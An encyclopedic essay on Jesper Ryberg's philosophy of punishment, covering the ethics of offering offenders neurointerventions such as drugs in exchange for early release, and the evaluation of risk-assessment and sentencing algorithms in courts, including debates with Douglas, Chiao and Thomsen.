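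Doctors may not normally treat a competent adult who refuses, even to save his life. The strongest objection from bodily integrity is that committing a crime does not entitle the state to interfere inside the offender's body. Ryberg denies that such rights rule out all neurointerventions, and his comparison with prison applies here too. Anyone who thinks the state may lock an offender up for four years already accepts that it may override one of his most important rights, and so needs to explain why a daily pill would be worse. Perhaps there is a special objection to entering the body that does not apply to confining it. That is easier to believe of surgery than of a pill, and Ryberg calls it clearly unacceptable to force brain surgery on an offender if it would severely affect his life and prevent little crime. So his answer works for mild treatments. However, bodily integrity may not be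 the only reason to require consent. *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* (Holmen 2021) also considers harm, self-ownership and trust.

### Consent when the alternative is prison

Much depends on whether the man really agrees. If he refuses, he spends two more years in prison, so the offer of treatment looks like coercion. Ryberg (2015) notes that schemes offering treatment in return for early release, or instead of prison, had become increasingly popular over the previous ten or fifteen years.

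Whether the prison's offer is acceptable depends partly on how severely the state may punish the man in the first place. If four years is the right sentence, the prison is offering him something better than he was entitled to. If two years would have been right, the prison is setting a condition on freedom it already owes him. The offer is then closer to a threat, like that of a robber who says "your money or your life", which gives the victim a choice but takes away something he was entitled to keep.

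The Norwegian philosopher Lene Bomann-Larsen argued in 2011 that prisoners can give valid consent in such circumstances, but that the offer must also be appropriate. In her view, the treatment has to target the behaviour the offender was convicted of. A prison could therefore offer an aggression-lowering drug to a man convicted of assault, but not to a fraudster with a violent temper.

In their 2013 comment, Ryberg and Petersen replied that Bomann-Larsen's analysis of offers does not support this restriction, and that even if the analysis is correct, wider treatment is not necessarily inappropriate. The fraudster's case supports their view. If he understands the drug and wants to go home, refusing to make the offer leaves him with fewer options and no obvious benefit. The restriction is more plausible as a limit on the state, which might otherwise use prison sentences to remake parts of people's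 characters that have nothing to do with their crimes. That is a reason for the state to be careful about which offers it makes, but it does not show that the fraudster's consent would be invalid.

### History and the role of doctors

States have treated offenders' brains before. Doctors tried to cure offenders of crime with methods ranging from drugs to lobotomy, often without informed consent and with terrible results. Ryberg also cites an estimate that by the end of the 1960s, researchers conducted about 90 per cent of American phase 1 drug studies, the first tests of new drugs in humans, on prison inmates.

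Ryberg thinks the history shows how much a treatment in practice can differ from what its supporters had in mind. It gives the man in the example good reason to ask who will monitor the side effects and whether he can stop taking the drug. But Ryberg does not conclude that new treatments must be wrong because earlier ones were, since a new drug can be safe and useful even if previous drugs were neither.

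If the state offers a prisoner release on condition that he takes a drug, a doctor would probably have to prescribe it. Ryberg devotes a chapter of *Neurointerventions, Crime, and Punishment* to physicians, since it might be acceptable for the state to offer a treatment but wrong for doctors to provide it. One worry is that doctors should act for their patients' benefit, while the purpose of this drug is to protect other people. If the prisoner tolerates the drug well and wants to be released, prescribing it benefits him too. But if it makes him ill and stopping would send him back to prison, his doctor's medical advice also affects his liberty.

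### Caution about actual penal systems

In the book's last chapter, *Neurointerventions and Criminal Justice Practice*, Ryberg reconsiders many of his earlier conclusions in light of how penal systems actually work. His chapter for Ligthart and colleagues draws on the same material and uses the United States as its main example. He thinks courts there punish too severely, so he expects officials would misuse neurointerventions for some of the same reasons.

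One reason is that the public reacts differently to two kinds of mistake. If officials release the man without the drug and he attacks someone, voters know whom to blame, but hardly anyone notices if officials medicate a man who would have been harmless anyway. Officials therefore have an incentive to treat too many people for too long, especially where voters elect judges and prosecutors. Ryberg cites a review of tools for predicting violence in which, on average, 42 per cent of the predictions that someone would be violent were correct. If a state medicated everyone predicted to be violent, about 58 in every 100 would take the drug unnecessarily.

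He also fears that officials would choose drugs even when rehabilitation programmes would work better or do less harm, because they already neglect such programmes in favour of prison. He expects legislators to ignore the research, and quotes Tonry's complaint that they passed three-strikes and similar laws because these seemed intuitively plausible, morally appropriate or politically expedient.

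Ryberg tests these fears against chemical castration, which some American states and European countries already use on sex offenders. The drugs lower testosterone, and a review of the evidence found that they reduce reoffending. But some American laws also cover offenders who have no sexual disorder, a group in which some studies found a low risk of reoffending. The legal scholar John Stinneford found it hard to imagine a state ever deciding that an offender no longer needed treatment. More than a decade after the first American laws, the psychologists Marnie Rice and Grant Harris reported that little was known about the treatment's long-term effects on health. Ryberg says only that this record does not dispel his worries. It supports little more than that, because the public hates sex offenders more than most other criminals, and politicians might be more careful with a drug for violent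 men.

Over-punishment can also be a reason in favour of treatment. If an offender deserved two years in prison but was sentenced to more, taking a drug in exchange for release after two years spares him the excess. Ryberg accepts that treatment may be the least evil option when the only alternative is to punish someone too much. It is harder to say whether a state should introduce such a scheme, because legislators might respond by lengthening sentences to make the offers more tempting, or by adding the drug to the full prison term. The answer could be different in a country with short sentences and good medical oversight.

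Some people worry that philosophers who defend neurointerventions in theory will help politicians who want to use them badly. In the 2021 article, Ryberg agrees that researchers share responsibility for the foreseeable misuse of their work, but he finds no evidence that this debate has done such harm. He says that politicians rarely read the journals and are already good at finding arguments for being tough on crime, and that most of what philosophers write about compulsory brain surgery and similar treatments is sceptical. Still, his own view would be easy to quote selectively. The Uehiro Centre's *Video Interview* summarises it as saying that there are no good objections in principle to using neurointerventions to prevent crime, but that states should not use them at present.

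These claims are compatible because they need different kinds of support. Ryberg can defeat an objection to all possible treatments by finding one case, real or imaginary, in which the objection fails. But he needs evidence about what a state's legislators, judges and doctors would probably do to advise that state against treating offenders now. He is cautious about sentencing algorithms for similar reasons.

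## From predicting crime to algorithmic sentencing

Ryberg's work on artificial intelligence began with the prediction of crime. In his chapter of *Predictive Sentencing* (2019), which he edited with de Keijser and Roberts, he considers whether a court can sentence offenders according to the danger they pose and still give them what they deserve. In 2020 he published a paper on the accuracy of risk assessment algorithms, programs that estimate how likely an offender is to commit new crimes. *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited with Roberts, also covers sentencing algorithms, which recommend or determine the sentence in an individual case. Most of his papers from 2023 to 2025 are about sentencing algorithms.

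In a K-News interview shortly after the 2022 book, which Norstedts Juridik published in Swedish as *Är algoritmer lösningen på domstolarnas resursproblem?*, Ryberg discussed how courts might use algorithms but not why he had taken up the subject. His works suggest that he did so because judging how bad a mistaken prediction is requires knowing how much punishment is too much, and a program that proposes sentences raises that question directly.

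### Algorithms in court

American courts have used risk assessment algorithms for more than two decades. By 2023, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, nearly every state used them in pretrial, sentencing or parole decisions. The best known is COMPAS, which uses 137 facts about an offender. The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and that age and number of previous convictions were enough to match its accuracy.

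Judges do not always pay attention to these tools. The Montreal article draws on interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in one state, where the tool was meant to identify people who could safely avoid prison. Judges routinely ignored it, and some did not know their courts were supposed to be using it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a milder case in Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentencing in response to the tool but later relied on it less.

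Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a clearer effect. When the program recommended an alternative such as probation, low-risk offenders were 16 per cent more likely to avoid prison for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. About 14 per cent reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with almost 26 per cent when the judge imprisoned them anyway. This gap does not prove that prison caused the extra crime, since the judges may have noticed signs of danger that the program missed.

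Sentencing algorithms are much rarer. Ryberg says that courts in Malaysia, for example, have used them for crimes including rape and drug possession, and notes that China's State Council has announced plans for "intelligent courts". In the K-News interview that Norstedts Juridik translated, he said that Danish courts did not use algorithms to help decide punishments, and that no country yet let a program take over sentencing from the judge.

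### Why the more accurate tool can be the worse one

Ryberg (2020), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and Predictive Accuracy*, argues that a court choosing between two risk assessment algorithms can be wrong to pick the more accurate one. An accuracy score gives equal weight to false positives (predictions that someone will reoffend when he would not have) and false negatives (predictions that someone will not reoffend when he does), although one kind of error may be much worse than the other. The balance between the two, called the tool's error profile, therefore also matters.

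Ryberg compares the tools with Covid tests. A false positive kept a healthy person at home for a few days, while a false negative let an infectious person go out and meet others. A less accurate test could therefore be better if it missed fewer infections.

In sentencing, false positives may be the worse errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that two tools each assess 1,000 offenders. Tool A makes 150 false positives and 50 false negatives, so it is 80 per cent accurate. Tool B makes 50 false positives and 200 false negatives, so it is 75 per cent accurate. If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, the weighted total of errors is 3 × 150 + 50 = 500 for tool A and 3 × 50 + 200 = 350 for tool B, so the court should choose tool B even though it is wrong more often. The tools are equally good if a false positive is one and a half times as bad, and tool A is better if the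 ratio is lower.

The right ratio depends partly on what the court does with the prediction. If it adds two years in prison, a false positive deprives a harmless person of two years of freedom. If it adds a weekly course in anger management, the harm is small. Two courts could therefore have good reason to choose different tools. The harm from a false negative depends on the crime that follows, which could be a theft or a murder.

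Some retributivists use desert to set a maximum punishment. For them, a false positive is much worse if the extra time takes the sentence above that maximum. But they cannot tell when this happens without knowing how severe the maximum is, so they face the anchoring problem again.

A technical reply to Ryberg's argument is that many tools give each offender a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an offender counts as high risk. Raising tool A's cut-off would reduce its false positives and increase its false negatives, and at some cut-off it might produce fewer of both than tool B. So the argument does not show that a court should prefer a tool that is worse at telling future reoffenders from other people. But whoever sets the cut-off still has to decide how many false negatives are worth accepting to avoid one false positive.

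### When a program sentences better than a judge

Ryberg also argues that, except in extreme cases, nobody can yet say when a sentencing algorithm does a better job than a judge. He makes this argument in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his chapter in the Oxford handbook he edited. In his 2024 paper, he considers the parallel question about two competing algorithms. To isolate the problem, he assumes that engineers have dealt with bias, secrecy and cost.

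Ryberg objects to the standard that a sentencing program is good enough when it gives the same sentences as judges, because judges make mistakes. If bias leads a judge to give an offender eight months in prison instead of six, a program that recommends six months is wrong by this standard. Hospitals do not evaluate scan-reading software this way, because they hope it will find what radiologists miss.

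A defender of the standard could compare the program with the average of many judges, which would reduce the effect of individual judges' random errors but not of a bias that most judges share. Ryberg cites many studies finding that courts in the United States and elsewhere treat black and brown people more harshly.

The alternative is to ask which sentences agree best with the correct theory of punishment. Ryberg accepts this in principle but does not think anyone can apply it yet. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and none of the main candidates is precise enough. A consequentialist usually lacks the evidence to say whether six or seven months would have better effects, while a retributivist faces the anchoring problem. Either could reject a program that gave every thief a life sentence, but would struggle to choose between programs that all seem to do a reasonable job.

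Since so many theorists believe that offenders are punished too severely, Ryberg also considers a simpler rule, that the more lenient program is better. This works if one program is more lenient in every case. But suppose one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, another gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all these sentences are too long. The first program is more lenient to two of the three offenders, but the second imposes one month less in total. Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has explained how to choose between them. He expects such mixed results to be common, because courts will probably consider only programs that stay close to existing sentences.

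### Douglas's proposal

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas, who had co-written a chapter in the 2022 volume, suggested a way to compare sentencing programs. Researchers would ask experts with different views on punishment what the best sentence would be in a range of cases, and use the mean or median answer in each case as the target. The better program would be the one whose sentences came closer to the targets overall. Douglas offered this as a rule of thumb that would very likely identify the better program, without claiming that the average is by definition the right sentence.

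Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, welcomed the idea, partly because it can deal with mixed results like those above, but he made three objections. The first is that experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as the amount. If one expert recommends prison and another recommends against it, it is unclear what the average would be.

His second objection applies even when everyone recommends prison. Suppose a consequentialist concludes that one year is right for a certain crime, and a retributivist concludes that three years is. The average is two years, which is wrong according to both theories. Ryberg does not see why a program that recommends two years is any closer to the truth than one that recommends one year or three.

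Douglas could answer that two years is the safer choice, since it can't be wrong by more than a year if one of the experts is right. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, a one-year sentence has an even chance of being correct and an even chance of being two years out, so its expected error is also one year. The two-year sentence is therefore better only if a two-year error is more than twice as bad as a one-year error. Many people find that plausible, but in his paper on disparity Ryberg considers a similar view about over-punishment and says that nobody, to his knowledge, has defended it.

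The third objection, perhaps the most important in Ryberg's view, is that the experts' theories often do not yield a sentence, so there may be nothing to average. Experts could still guess, but their guesses might depend more on the sentences they are used to than on their theories. The average would then reproduce some of the faults of existing practice.

### Programs that advise judges

A judge could also keep the final decision and use the program for advice. In 2018 the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposed a program that learns from past cases and tells judges how they and their colleagues have usually sentenced similar offenders. Judges could depart from its prediction, and would have to give their reasons. Chiao hoped this would reduce disparity, the different treatment of similar cases. A study in Nebraska, for example, found that one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months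 in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

Ryberg replies that more uniform sentences are not necessarily better if they are uniformly too severe. Suppose that three judges would give 8, 12 and 16 months for the same crime, that the program changes these sentences to 11, 12 and 13, and that the right sentence is 6. One offender's sentence is three months longer, another's is three months shorter, and the average sentence is still six months too long. Equal treatment may still matter, but how to weigh it against the fitting punishment is still an unsolved problem.

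He calls the underlying difficulty "the dilemma of AI-based sentencing". A program that learns from actual sentences will repeat their flaws. To train one on ideal sentences instead, somebody would first have to work out those sentences for a large number of cases, and if they differed greatly from current practice, the authorities would not accept the program.

In a 2025 paper on penal systems that fall short of the ideal, Ryberg proposed a compromise. Khalili Paji, Davoodabadi and Ebrahimi describe it in *Feasibility of Applying Algorithmic Criminal Justice in the Sentencing phase*, which also considers Iranian law. The judge decides on a sentence before seeing a computer program's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not influence the first decision. The judge then enters the sentence and the facts of the case, and the program calculates its recommendation from earlier cases.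 The program discards the recommendation if it is more severe than the judge's sentence, but if it is more lenient, the judge sees it and can reconsider.

In the example, the judge who chose 16 months would see a recommendation of 12, and the judge who chose 8 would see none. If the first judge accepted it, the sentences would be 8, 12 and 12 months, and the average would fall from 12 to about 10.7. The scheme therefore reduces over-punishment without a database of ideal sentences, although it can't shorten sentences that are already typical. Judges might also learn to start with longer sentences, knowing that the program could only suggest a reduction.

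Any such program needs a description of the crime, and describing a crime adequately can be very complicated. In *Criminal Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ryberg asks when this "input problem" is an ethical problem and suggests ways to design and use programs that would lessen the harm. The problem also makes it uncertain whether the programs would save time. Ryberg told K-News, in the interview Norstedts Juridik published in Swedish, that little is known about how long it would take to enter all the details of a complicated case.

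Transparency is a further concern. In the same interview, Ryberg described an American who was sentenced to six years in prison partly because an algorithm rated him high risk. The man could not find out the reason for the rating because the company that made the algorithm treated its workings as a trade secret. Ryberg said this fell short of normal legal standards and that offenders need an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would bar courts from using an unexplainable "black box" when an interpretable program performs equally well. But to apply her rule to sentencing, a court would need the measure of performance that Ryberg thinks is missing.

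### Should a program replace the judge?

The contributors to the 2022 volume disagreed about how far courts should go in using algorithms. In a chapter written with M. Schwarze, Roberts argued that algorithms should supplement sentencing judges, not replace them. This is more cautious than full automation, but Ryberg points out that it still faces the problem he raised. To know whether the advice improves sentencing, one has to compare the sentences judges give with and without it and decide which are better.

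Chiao thinks that critics unfairly compare programs with an ideal that no court has achieved, when they should compare them with the judges that courts actually have. Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, their chapter of the book, that we can't recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal it is supposed to bring closer. This goes a little too far. If judges give white offenders six months and black offenders eight for the same crime, we can see without a complete theory of punishment that closing the gap is an improvement in at least one respect. But a program could close it by giving everyone six months or everyone eight, and choosing between these does require a view about how severe the punishment should be.

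Frej Klem Thomsen defends the most radical position. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a draft of his chapter for the volume, Thomsen (2020) argues that letting a program determine sentences is permissible in principle. A well-designed program would be free of an individual judge's biases and inconsistency, and better at weighing many factors. People would still have considerable discretion, because prosecutors would choose the charges and a judge might have to tell the program whether there were mitigating circumstances.

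Thomsen would have programmers write the rules directly, using theories of punishment, rather than have the program learn from past cases. Machine learning can predict rain because there are reliable records of when it rained, but there is no comparable record of just sentences. Where theories conflict, he would weigh what each recommends by how likely the theory is to be true. Ryberg agrees that there is little point in training a program on unjust sentences, but the two disagree about whether existing theories are detailed enough to program. If Ryberg is right that they do not yield precise sentences, Thomsen's method has the same difficulty as Douglas's average.

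Thomsen's main worry is that penal populism, in which politicians support harsh punishments because they are popular, would lead states to misuse the technology. A government that controlled the program could lengthen thousands of sentences by changing a few numbers, without persuading any judges. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that states perhaps ought not to try it. Ryberg reached a similar conclusion about neurointerventions.

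In 2024 the Carlsberg Foundation awarded Ryberg and Petersen DKK 21,168,131 for a research centre on these questions. Roskilde University describes the centre, CenCAI, as the first in the world devoted to the ethics of AI in criminal justice. Its researchers are studying whether courts may ever use black-box AI, what the risks are in populist penal systems, and whether AI could increase trust in the courts. Roskilde University's *Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI)* lists four postdoctoral researchers and two PhD fellows among the staff. The postdocs include Thomsen and Sebastian Jon Holmen, who has written on consent to neurointerventions.
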